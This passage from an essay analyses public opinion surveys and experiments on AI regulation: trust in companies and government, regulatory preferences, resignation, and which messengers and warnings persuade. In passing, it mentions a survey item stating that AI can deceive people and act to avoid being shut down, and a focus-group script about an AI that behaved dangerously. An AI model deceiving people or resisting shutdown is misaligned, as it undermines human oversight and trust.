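Separating distrust from worry requires data on individuals. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed a December 2025 online survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.28 overall and 5.40 in the United States. They also rated AI as an opportunity or a risk, and reported their confidence in technology companies.

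The two political scientists then used a regression to estimate how much support for regulation varied with people's view of AI when they were alike in other measured respects, including age, education, income, occupation, knowledge of AI, political ideology, trust in government and country. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than otherwise similar people who saw it as an opportunity. That difference is fairly large, about the same as between the most and least educated respondents.

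Trust in technology firms made much less difference, and its effect was the opposite of what the control hypothesis predicts. People with high trust scored 0.13 points higher on support for regulation than people with low trust. The standard error is 0.08, so the estimate could easily be off by that much because of who happened to take the survey. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.29. Because this includes zero, Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that trust has no statistically significant association with support.

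The full results contain a small inconsistency. The table of coefficients has a star beside this one, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5 percent of the time. The coefficient and its standard error imply about 10 percent, which agrees with the text. In a second model, which only separates people who agreed that AI requires regulation from those who didn't, high trust raises the odds of agreeing by about 30 percent, and that result does pass the 5 percent test. Both models therefore point weakly toward trusting people wanting more regulation. In the first model, even at the end of the range most favorable to the control hypothesis, distrustful people would be only 0.02 points keener on regulation, on a seven-point scale.

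The regression could still miss part of the effect of distrust, because it compares people who see the same amount of risk. Distrust of AI companies may lead people to see AI as more dangerous, and therefore to want more regulation. But the unadjusted correlation between trust and support for regulation is also close to zero, at 0.04. People who trust technology firms see less risk in AI, which should make them less interested in regulation. They also seem slightly more supportive of it than equally worried people who distrust the firms, and the two tendencies roughly cancel out.

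I wouldn't say "trust makes people want rules" is a safe reading of the small positive coefficient either.

Some people choose high numbers on every scale, which would make trust and support appear correlated. About 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and careless answers make any real relationship look weaker. The trust question covered technology companies in general, so a person who likes Apple and distrusts OpenAI might have counted as trusting. Because the regression combines seven countries, it could miss a relationship that exists only in the United States.

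Older American data don't settle the question. Zhang and Dafoe's regression was about support for developing AI, not support for rules. They also found in 2018 that 82 percent of Americans thought AI or robots needed careful management, but that could mean management by the companies themselves.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) examines the demand for law, using telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. Ninety percent wanted legal requirements for AI. In a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help to predict which others, the best predictor of support was a person's view of the European Union's planned AI rules. Among people who thought those rules weren't strict enough, 93 percent wanted legal requirements. Even among those who thought them too strict, 73 percent did. Support also varied with voting intention,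 at 94 percent on the left and 88 percent on the right.

The German survey didn't ask about trust in companies, but it does suggest why the effect of distrust might be hard to detect. Fear that AI would become uncontrollable explained less than 1 percent of the variation in whether people wanted legal requirements, because nine in ten wanted them and there was little disagreement to explain. The fear made a large difference to how strict people wanted the rules to be. Of those who strongly agreed with it, 48 percent thought the EU's rules too weak, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly disagreed. Distrust of AI companies could likewise predict support for tough measures, such as slowing development, without predicting whether people think AI "requires regulation".

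### Whether agreement in polls is cheap

Support near 90 percent is also suspicious. Agreeing with a pollster is easy, "independent" and "safety" are attractive words, and many respondents have probably never thought about the rules in question. If the support is mostly politeness, it hardly matters whether distrustful people express more of it.

Some of this support is weak. Verasight didn't let people say they were unsure about the three regulations, so everyone had to support or oppose each one. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, did offer that option when it surveyed 1,007 likely voters in the same month. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 71 percent supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13 percent opposed it. Among those who gave an opinion, support was 85 percent, close to Verasight's 89 percent for independent review. Roughly one voter in six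 may therefore have no opinion unless a pollster requires an answer.

Verasight also found 69 percent support for a much more drastic idea, a bill that would make AI companies hand half of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Support was 64 percent in a randomly chosen half of the sample that was told Senator Bernie Sanders was the sponsor. Among Republicans, it was 48 percent with his name and 59 percent without it. Such a difference suggests that many people's support for the bill isn't very firm, and a real campaign over AI rules would involve far more than a sponsor's name.

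People might also want more regulation of AI because they want more regulation of everything. YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026) tests this by asking 1,116 adult citizens about a random selection from 45 industries. There is some general demand for regulation, since 54 percent wanted at least somewhat more for utilities, but AI was far ahead of the other industries. Fifty-nine percent wanted AI "much more regulated", compared with 44 percent for cryptocurrency, 37 percent for pharmaceuticals and 35 percent for tobacco. In a separate Verasight survey of 2,840 voters, 57 percent wanted significant regulation of AI and only 9 percent wanted minimal regulation.

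In Verasight's June survey, 75 percent of adults said tobacco companies do more harm than good, twice the 37 percent who said so of AI companies. If people wanted rules mainly for industries they disliked, demand for rules should have been much higher for tobacco than for AI, but it was not. Tobacco already faces strict rules, so people may see less left to add. Still, the demand for AI rules looks more like a response to a new and lightly regulated technology than a way to punish unpopular companies.

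The toughest of these tests came from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. In the survey described in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults read a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal before giving their view. Experts from both sides had reviewed the material. The proposals included a government test for AI programs that make important decisions about people, for example in hiring, banking or health care.

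Between 59 and 69 percent of respondents found the opposing arguments convincing, including the claim that too much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77 and 84 percent found the supporting arguments convincing, so many people must have seen merit in both. Afterward, 79 percent still favored the test, almost the same as the 81 percent in 2024. This is good evidence that support survives a fair debate, but weaker evidence that it would survive a political campaign in which one side may spend much more than the other. The proposals also concerned everyday decisions about people more than catastrophic risks.

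### Who should make the rules

Distrust may affect whom people want to write the rules, even if it doesn't affect whether they want rules. Lundgren and Tallberg's question about regulation didn't specify who would write them, and later in the survey they described self-regulation by technology firms as one form of regulation. A person who trusts the firms could therefore agree that AI requires regulation and hope that the firms would regulate themselves.

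Lundgren and Tallberg tested such preferences in a conjoint experiment. Each respondent compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Across all seven countries, people were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, but only 2.9 points more likely if government authorities would develop it.

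| Country | Advantage of safety over innovation (points) | Advantage of government over technology firms (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The preference for safety over innovation was strongest in the three rich countries. People in China had the strongest preference for government authority but almost no preference for safety over innovation, while Brazilians slightly preferred to let firms set the rules. People favored government authority over AI used in policing and warfare but had no clear preference for AI used in the workplace.

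People with high confidence in technology companies leaned only slightly toward government authority, while people with low confidence preferred it more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned this comparison and call it exploratory. It is still their study's best support for the control hypothesis, and it suggests a narrower version in which distrust makes people less willing to let companies write the rules but doesn't create the demand for rules.

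The American preference for government is much weaker in this experiment than in ordinary polls. Both proposals in a pair had the same kind of author about 43 percent of the time. In the remaining pairs, the 2.8-point advantage implies that 52 or 53 percent of Americans chose government over the firms. In an AI Policy Institute poll, voters preferred government-led to company-led safety standards by 62 to 24 percent.

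Wording probably explains much of that gap. The company-led option in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) specified that companies would judge for themselves whether they were meeting their own standards, and the question mentioned risks to national security. Lundgren and Tallberg only named "technology firms". Careless answers probably also pulled Lundgren and Tallberg's result toward an even split, since 44 percent of their American respondents failed the attention check.

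After the same adjustment, the conjoint experiment shows about 65 percent of Americans preferring safety and 35 percent preferring innovation. In its poll, Fox News asked people directly what regulation should prioritize, and 80 percent chose protecting public interests while 19 percent chose promoting innovation. The preference for safety is thus smaller when people have to weigh it against other features of a proposal, but it shrinks far less than the preference for government does.

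There are other reasons to be somewhat cautious about the AI Policy Institute's results. The institute calls its research independent, but it publishes polls for policymakers and draws conclusions that favor binding rules. It recruited its sample from opt-in online panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Its report says that most policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection, but in the published wording, several of the main questions include no objection to safety standards, such as their cost or the delay they might cause.

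The most informative results show how voters' choices changed with the options they were given. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, and a temporary ban on building more powerful AI to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent. But when they could choose either standards or the ban, 66 percent chose standards and only 21 percent chose the ban. Most of the 63 percent apparently wanted some kind of control and chose the only one available, so that figure probably overstates support for halting AI development.

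People who distrust AI companies and want more regulation may be worried about severe risks as well as familiar ones. In Verasight's June survey, 46 percent of respondents were very concerned about AI systems that humans can no longer control or shut down, and 47 percent were very concerned about job losses. The AI Policy Institute found that 84 percent agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, but this figure is less reliable because the statement began by telling people that the risk was serious.

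Distrust of technology executives also doesn't always lead to support for a regulator. In August 2023, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported an early AI Policy Institute survey in which 82 percent of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, but only 56 percent supported a federal agency to do it. So at least 26 percent of voters distrusted the executives but didn't support the agency, which is almost a third of those who distrusted the executives. Some of them may have distrusted the agency too. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, the correlation between trust in technology companies and trust in government is 0.44, the strongest among the attitudes they compared, so many of the people who most distrust the companies also have little confidence in government.

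## How distrust of government affects the demand for rules

More Americans lack confidence in the government to regulate AI than in the companies that make it. In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 67 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024, and 59 percent lacked confidence in US companies. At least 26 percent of adults must therefore have lacked confidence in both. If the two views were unrelated, the overlap would be about 40 percent. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who distrust technology companies tend to distrust government too, so the overlap is probably higher.

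CBS News found similar doubts in May, when two-thirds of Americans thought government policy certainly or probably wouldn't ensure appropriate uses of AI. Republicans were divided, but majorities across age groups and education levels were doubtful. The doubters were especially likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs, so many of the most worried people expected little help from the government.

In a Fox News poll from the same week, 77 percent of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). That is compatible with the CBS result. People may think action is urgent because they don't see the government taking any.

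In the Fox News poll, 54 percent of voters said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, 51 percent said the federal government should and 39 percent said state governments should. The industry's narrow lead doesn't mean that voters trust it, since people who want companies to pay for the harm they cause may not trust those companies to check whether the harm has been fixed.

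### Choosing between companies and government

When pollsters make people choose between the government and AI companies, more choose the government. Verasight conducted its June survey during a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new AI model. Asked who should have final authority in such disputes, 49 percent of respondents chose the government and 15 percent chose AI companies. Support for the government was almost the same among Democrats (53 percent) and Republicans (52 percent).

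Far fewer people trusted the government's judgment. When Verasight asked whom they trusted more to judge the safety of AI models, 30 percent said the government, 14 percent said Anthropic, and 56 percent chose neither. So at least 19 percent of adults must have wanted the government to have the final say but did not trust it more than Anthropic to judge a model's safety. Some of them may like Anthropic better than other AI companies, since only the question about trust named it.

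Two surveys together suggest that many adults want the federal government to have power over AI that they don't expect it to use well. Verasight found 81 percent support for letting the government block a risky AI system, while 67 percent of people in the Pew survey lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. If both figures are right, at least 48 percent of adults hold both views. If one in six of Verasight's respondents had no real opinion, the minimum would still be about a third.

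### Why people might want corrupt regulators

Economists have studied a more extreme version of this attitude. In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), Aghion, Algan and colleagues asked why people in countries with bad governments want more government intervention. They answered with a mathematical model in which regulation can be worth having even when officials are corrupt.

Everyone in the model grows up either honest or dishonest and may then start a business. Honest owners harm nobody, but dishonest owners harm everyone else, for example by polluting or selling unsafe goods, and do more damage than their businesses could ever earn. Voters decide whether to let all businesses open or to require owners to get a permit from an official. The officials come from the same population as the owners, so a country with many dishonest owners also has many dishonest officials. Honest officials refuse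 everybody because they can't tell honest owners from dishonest ones, while dishonest officials sell permits.

Suppose everyone is dishonest, businesses earn between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5, and each business does 2 units of damage. Without regulation, every business opens and society loses 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 per person.

With regulation, officials set the bribe that brings in the most money. If the bribe is *b*, a share 1 − *b* of businesses can afford it, so officials maximize *b*(1 − *b*) and charge 0.5. Only the half of businesses that earn more than this open, and they earn 0.75 on average. Society loses 0.5 × (2 − 0.75) = 0.625 per person. The bribes only move money from owners to officials, but they keep half of the harmful businesses from opening, so corrupt regulation cuts the loss by more than half. Aghion and colleagues summarize the voters' reasoning as "Government is bad, but business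 is worse." With the same numbers, voters are better off regulating whenever more than about 27 percent of people are dishonest.

Causation also runs the other way in the model. People who expect to live among bribe-takers have more reason to raise dishonest children, so heavy regulation and low trust can sustain each other.

Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries and found that distrust of other people accounted for about a third of the variation in how many steps the law required to open a business. They also used survey data in which individuals rated, on a ten-point scale, whether people should provide for themselves or the government should take more responsibility. People with no confidence at all in major companies scored 0.20 points closer to government responsibility than others in the same country with similar age, sex, education and income. For people with no confidence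 in civil servants, the difference was 0.03 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Distrust of companies was associated with wanting a bigger role for government, and distrust of officials didn't noticeably reduce that preference. This resembles what the AI polls suggest, but a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale is small, and the question was about providing for people, not controlling a dangerous product.

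Surveys in formerly communist countries show a similar pattern. People who distrusted the government were about 3 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, even though planning would give that government more control. Those who distrusted foreign companies were about 8 points more likely to prefer one.

But the link between distrust and regulation didn't hold among poor countries. Aghion and colleagues attribute this partly to formerly communist countries that had removed controls while trust was still low. Comparing countries also can't show how much distrust causes regulation and how much regulation causes distrust.

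Applying the theory to AI raises a further problem. In the model, every dishonest business does the same damage, so it doesn't matter that only the highest earners can afford the bribe. In AI, the companies with the most money to influence officials are often also building the most powerful systems, so a corrupt regulator could stop small firms and let the most dangerous projects through. This is an inference from the model, but it resembles the regulatory capture that 43 percent of Verasight's respondents saw in the companies' own proposals. Someone who expects this outcome could reasonably think a corrupt AI regulator is worse than none.

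### When distrust of government weakens support

In *Why Trust Matters* (2006), political scientist Marc Hetherington argues that distrust of government makes Americans less willing to support public programs. He uses the failed health care reform of the 1990s as an example. People who felt they could afford coverage turned against the reform because they feared that a large new federal bureaucracy would make things worse for them.

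Trust in government doesn't affect support for every policy equally. Rudolph and Evans (2005) argue in *Political Trust, Ideology, and Public Support for Government Spending* that trust matters when a policy requires people to sacrifice their material interests or their principles. Conservatives have to trust the government before they will accept more spending, because it goes against their principles. In an interview with Sides (2015), Hetherington and Thomas Rudolph gave an example involving liberals, who were much more likely to support the Iraq war if they trusted the government under George W. Bush. During the recession that followed, trust made no difference to support for tax cuts, which required no sacrifice.

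Most of the evidence for this theory is correlational. Macdonald's *Trust in government and American public opinion toward foreign aid* found that Americans who trusted the government were more supportive of foreign aid spending. The data included repeated interviews with the same people, but trust still might not be the cause.

Peyton (2020), in *Does Trust in Government Increase Support for Redistribution?*, tested causation with three survey experiments about political corruption. The experiments produced large increases in trust but had a negligible effect on support for redistribution, about the same as in two placebo experiments. This is strong evidence against a simple version of Hetherington's theory, at least for redistribution. However, a brief experiment may miss the effects of distrust built up over decades.

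Even if Hetherington is right, distrust of government may matter less for AI rules than it did for health care. If companies had to test their AI systems, most voters would give up nothing they would notice. Slowing AI development would be a sacrifice for people who expect AI to cure their diseases, but Marta doesn't expect a cure and Dennis doesn't expect to be able to afford one. People who doubt the benefit claims have less to lose from strict rules, so they shouldn't need to trust the government much to support them. This is an inference, and it would fail if people came to believe that the rules would raise prices or take away products they use.

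The change of president in 2025 provides a rough test of whether distrust depends on which party holds office. The share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54 percent in 2024 to 74 percent in 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent. Sides quotes Hetherington and Rudolph describing the same partisan pattern in general trust: in 2010, with Barack Obama in office, more than half of Republicans said they never trusted the government in Washington.

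In Verasight's June 2026 survey, 83 percent of Democrats and 80 percent of Republicans supported letting the government block risky AI systems. If distrust strongly reduced the demand for rules, Democrats should have been less supportive than Republicans. But Democrats usually like regulation more, so their support may have fallen from an even higher level. Figures from 2024 on the same question would settle whether it did.

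Hetherington and Rudolph also found that people trust particular agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Defense, much more than "the government in Washington". They said trust in government rises when people think of it as protecting them. Campaigners might therefore get further by proposing a named agency with a narrow job than by asking voters to trust the government with AI, though Hetherington and Rudolph weren't studying AI.

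### Resignation

People may also want rules but do nothing to get them because they think resistance is futile. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) gave the name "digital resignation" to wanting to control what companies know about you but feeling unable to. They call it a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage this helplessness.

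Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015), in *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, surveyed Americans about personal data and found that more than half didn't want to lose control over their information but believed they already had. People who knew more about how marketers could use their data were more likely to give it up for a discount in a realistic scenario. Marketers had taken such exchanges as evidence that people were happy with the trade. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* instead explains them as resignation, which it defines as believing that a bad outcome is inevitable and feeling powerless to stop it.

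Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026), in *When the future feels foreclosed*, extend the idea to adolescents who use AI. They argue that teenagers find AI effortless but feel that it erodes their learning, and repeatedly try and fail to limit their use. In their account, this experience gradually weakens teenagers' belief that they can change anything, and talk of AI as inevitable weakens it further. The argument draws mainly on social theory, so it doesn't show how many teenagers feel this way or whether they will vote.

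The best data on whether Americans think advanced AI is inevitable come from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute. The polling firm surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and described "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. Sixty-seven percent thought such AI would be developed, and 23 percent thought something would prevent it. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, so roughly 40 percent or more must have both expected superhuman AI and wanted strict rules. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety.

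Expecting superhuman AI didn't seem to make people more relaxed about it. The firm scored respondents on how well they knew what AI could already do.

| Score on AI's current abilities | Expect superhuman AI | Want it never, or only once it is safe and controllable |
|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 72% |
| Moderate | 66% | 64% |
| Low | 54% | 49% |

The groups that most expected superhuman AI were also the most opposed to building it under current conditions. This is partly because the firm gave respondents a higher score for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and anyone who believes those things has more reason to worry.

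Age groups can be compared without using the score. Only 14 percent of people aged 55 and over thought something would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 28 percent of younger adults. Yet older people were the age group most likely to call regulation urgent in the Fox News poll, the opposite of what we would expect if a sense of inevitability weakened the demand for rules.

There are reasons to treat the survey cautiously. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Before answering, respondents read that several companies were trying to build it and that many researchers thought it could arrive within months of expert-level AI, which probably made its development seem more likely. Respondents could also support more than one proposal, such as both heavy regulation and a pause.

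A larger problem is that resigned people would give much the same answers. Half of Bryson Gillette's respondents expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, even though most wanted strong ones. Draper and Turow would predict this gap between what people want and what they expect. The survey is good evidence that people who think AI is inevitable still want rules, but it can't show whether they would do anything to get them.

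A person who tells CBS that government policy will fail may be giving up, or may be about to vote against the government. To tell which, researchers would have to do what the 2026 polls on confidence in government don't, which is to ask people whether they felt able to influence AI policy and then record whether they contacted a legislator, gave money or changed their vote.

One in five of Bryson Gillette's respondents trusted no one for guidance on AI safety, as did 30 percent of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. People who opposed AI development under current conditions were more likely to trust no one than people who accepted it. This suggests that deep distrust often goes with strong opposition to AI, but perhaps also with little hope that anyone will act on that opposition.

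### Rules for people who trust neither side

None of these polls shows which rules people prefer if they distrust both AI companies and the government, so any claim about their preferences is mostly inference. They would probably want rules that leave as little as possible to the judgment of company executives or political appointees.

Independent testing is the most obvious candidate. Bryson Gillette's respondents trusted university researchers most for guidance on AI safety. They ranked international scientific organizations and national regulatory agencies highest when asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, followed by independent scientific organizations and then AI companies. Priya, who gives no weight to what executives say, might accept a university's test results if the company hadn't chosen or paid the testers. Credit-rating agencies were formally independent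 before the 2008 financial crisis, but the banks selling the bonds paid for the ratings.

An international tester would divide people more. Fox News found that 51 percent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while six in ten Republicans wanted independent action.

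Legal liability relies less on regulators, because an injured person can sue without waiting for an agency to act. It was also the most popular step in Anthropic's survey. Someone who distrusts officials may still trust a jury, and a company has to take the threat of damages seriously whatever its executives believe. But liability mainly works after the harm, so it offers no remedy for human extinction, and a company could go bankrupt long before it had paid for a major disaster.

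State laws might suit people who distrust the federal government more than their own state's. For now, that probably includes many Democrats in Democratic-run states. If trust continues to follow the party in power, state laws would appeal more to Republicans under a Democratic president. But in the Fox News poll, the share of voters who wanted states to have a great deal of responsibility for regulation was 12 points lower than the share who wanted the federal government to have it.

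A flat ban gives officials the least discretion. Dishonest officials in Aghion and colleagues' model make money by granting permission, and a ban without exceptions would leave them no legal permission to sell. The government would still have to enforce the ban, though, and officials could take bribes to ignore violations. Thirty percent of Bryson Gillette's respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. This view was more common among those who opposed its development under current conditions, who were also the group most likely to trust no one. A pause until developers prove safety has more support, but someone would have to decide when the proof was good enough.

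## Experiments on warnings and on who delivers them

Experiments could show whom people would believe about AI's dangers when they trust neither AI companies nor the government. But most experiments on AI have varied the message and kept the speaker the same, so much of what psychologists know about speakers comes from older research on other subjects.

### Arguing against one's own interest

Walster, Aronson and Abrahams showed in 1966 that even a disreputable speaker can persuade people if he seems to have nothing to gain. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a textbook chapter, describes one of their speakers, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement, as highly persuasive. Listeners had little reason to trust him, but they could see that he was arguing against his own interest.

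Eagly, Wood and Chaiken explained in 1978 how listeners reach such judgments. People who know something about a speaker's background and audience expect him to take a certain position. They can attribute that position to his circumstances if he takes it, but if he says the opposite, they infer that the facts must have been strong enough to overcome those circumstances.

The three psychologists also distinguished two biases a listener might suspect. A speaker with a knowledge bias honestly reports a one-sided view, while a speaker with a reporting bias knows better but won't say so. Priya, the accountant who gives no weight to what executives say, suspects a reporting bias. Someone else might think Amodei is sincere but suspect that years among people who worry about superintelligence have made his view of it one-sided.

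A criminal would clearly lose from stronger law enforcement, but what a chief executive loses by calling his own product dangerous is much less clear. The warning may frighten customers and invite regulation, which would make it an admission against his own interest. But it may also impress investors with the product's power, and listeners who think it does will take the warning as advertising.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI seriously threatens humanity, and then hears an AI executive warn that it does. If she sees the warning as an admission against the executive's own interest, she might expect an executive to give it 40 percent of the time if the danger were real and 4 percent of the time if it weren't. Her estimate should then rise to about 53 percent. If she sees it as good advertising, she might put those figures at 60 and 50 percent, and her estimate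 should rise only to about 12 percent. The warning should lower her estimate only if she thinks executives are more likely to give it when the danger isn't real than when it is.

Listeners don't always pay much attention to the speaker, though. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people a message with either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable person. Those who expected to discuss the topic afterward changed their minds more after reading six arguments, and the speaker's likability made no difference. Those who expected to discuss a different topic were more influenced by likability. Most people don't expect to discuss AI policy, so they may be more like the second group, but being likable is different from having a financial interest.

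Discounting can also wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first discounted material from untrustworthy sources but later came to accept it, because they no longer connected the material with its source. If AI messages work the same way, people who dismiss a warning as a sales pitch could still come to worry about it months later, and benefit claims they dismissed could start to seem plausible.

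### Executives' warnings in focus groups

The research firm Engagious came closest to testing executives' warnings, with dial tests in which participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

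The first script told participants to worry about catastrophic risks because Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious removed the executives and described a recent real incident in which an AI system had behaved dangerously. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering.

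Engagious changed several things at once, so its results don't show that the executives were the problem. It replaced an appeal to authority with a description of an event, and the second script might have worked better whoever the authorities had been. The new script also included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, after which participants began to mention films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious also replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is "dehumanizing", which did much better. More news about AI had also appeared between the rounds. To test the effect of the messenger alone, Engagious would have had to keep the first script and replace only the executives' names, for instance with those of university scientists.

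The summary also omits the number of participants and the dial scores. Focus groups are usually small, and people in them hear one another's opinions, so the difference between liberals and conservatives could come from a few talkative people.

Naming three executives together makes the result harder to interpret. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, a collection of open-ended survey answers, found that people's opinions of xAI's chatbot, Grok, depended less on the product than on what they already thought of Musk. Musk spent heavily to elect Donald Trump in 2024, so one might expect conservatives to take his warnings more seriously than liberals do. Conservatives may have discounted Altman and Amodei enough to outweigh Musk's influence, or they may be harder to persuade about catastrophic AI risk, whoever describes it.

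Although participants didn't believe the executives, in the first round they still supported all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophes. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" In these groups, discounting the warnings seems to have made people less afraid of catastrophe without greatly reducing their support for the policies.

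Engagious also tested an optimistic script that opposed the case for safety rules, and participants disbelieved many of its claims about rapid improvements in health and longevity, food production and the economy. They also didn't accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. They mostly doubted that AI would deliver these benefits, which is a little surprising because 57 percent of people in the Annenberg survey expected AI to help medical research. People may expect AI to help researchers without believing that it will greatly extend their lives. The optimistic script may also have been weaker than one an AI company would write.

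### Scientists and journalists

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomized who delivered the message, though their subject was electricity use rather than extinction. They assigned 2,142 Americans to read either nothing or a positive or negative text about AI's environmental effects, from either a scientist or a news outlet. The positive text described energy savings, and the negative one compared AI's energy use to that of whole countries.

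Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The positive text raised the average rating by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. The source hardly mattered. The negative text lowered ratings by 30.4 points when it came from a news outlet and by 28.4 when it came from a scientist. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the source affected only how much people preferred an AI-enabled refrigerator to a traditional one. With so many comparisons, that difference could easily be due to chance.

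The result suggests only that people don't much mind whether they hear from an expert or from a reporter who quotes one. The news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so the two sources were almost the same. Because neither would profit from being believed, the result doesn't show that people would treat a company executive the same way.

The positive text shows that people will believe good news about AI under some conditions. Its claims were modest, mainly about energy efficiency in buildings, and came from sources with no product to sell. The optimistic script in the Engagious tests promised far more. Neither study varied both the size of the promise and the speaker, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference.

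Large changes in belief produced only small changes in support for regulation. On another scale from −100 to 100, the negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points. The positive text lowered it by 4.2 points, which could have been chance. The negative text also lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points, while the positive text had no clear effect on them. Bad news about AI may affect people's other opinions of it more easily than good news does, but the texts differed in more than tone, because the negative one was about AI in general.

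### Promises and warnings from a politician

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested both promises and warnings on 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read a speech by a fictitious politician or no speech. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic speech, he predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. A balanced speech combined the two.

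Among people who read no speech, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45 percent said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows how each speech changed those figures, in percentage points.

| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

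The pessimistic speech made people more likely to want intervention but no more willing to act. They may have concluded that rules were needed without thinking that a signature would help. Far fewer people signed than said they were willing to. About 3 percent of the whole sample signed a petition on the website, though participants got the link only at the end of the survey.

The optimistic speech slightly reduced demand for intervention, and all of the reduction came from people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs. So benefit claims can sometimes persuade skeptics, at least when a politician makes them. But the politician also promised to act, and some participants may have liked that promise without believing his forecast. Part of the pessimistic speech's effect may also have come from its offer of protection.

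When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences between the groups in their policy preferences. In the meantime, Trump had won the US election and the German government had collapsed, either of which could have distracted people. The original effects were probably also larger than a real speech would produce, because participants had to correctly answer questions about what they had read before they could continue.

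These speeches were about jobs, so the results may not apply to warnings of catastrophe, but they suggest that campaigners shouldn't expect much from a single message. Most of the demand for intervention existed before anyone read a speech, and even the strongest speech added less than seven points to it.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Campaigners also have to choose which dangers to talk about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes, in a survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

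They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The average respondent saw each message about three times. A message scores high if people often pick it as most compelling and seldom as least. With this method, respondents can't call every message compelling, as they can when they rate each one separately.

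Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk ranked last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

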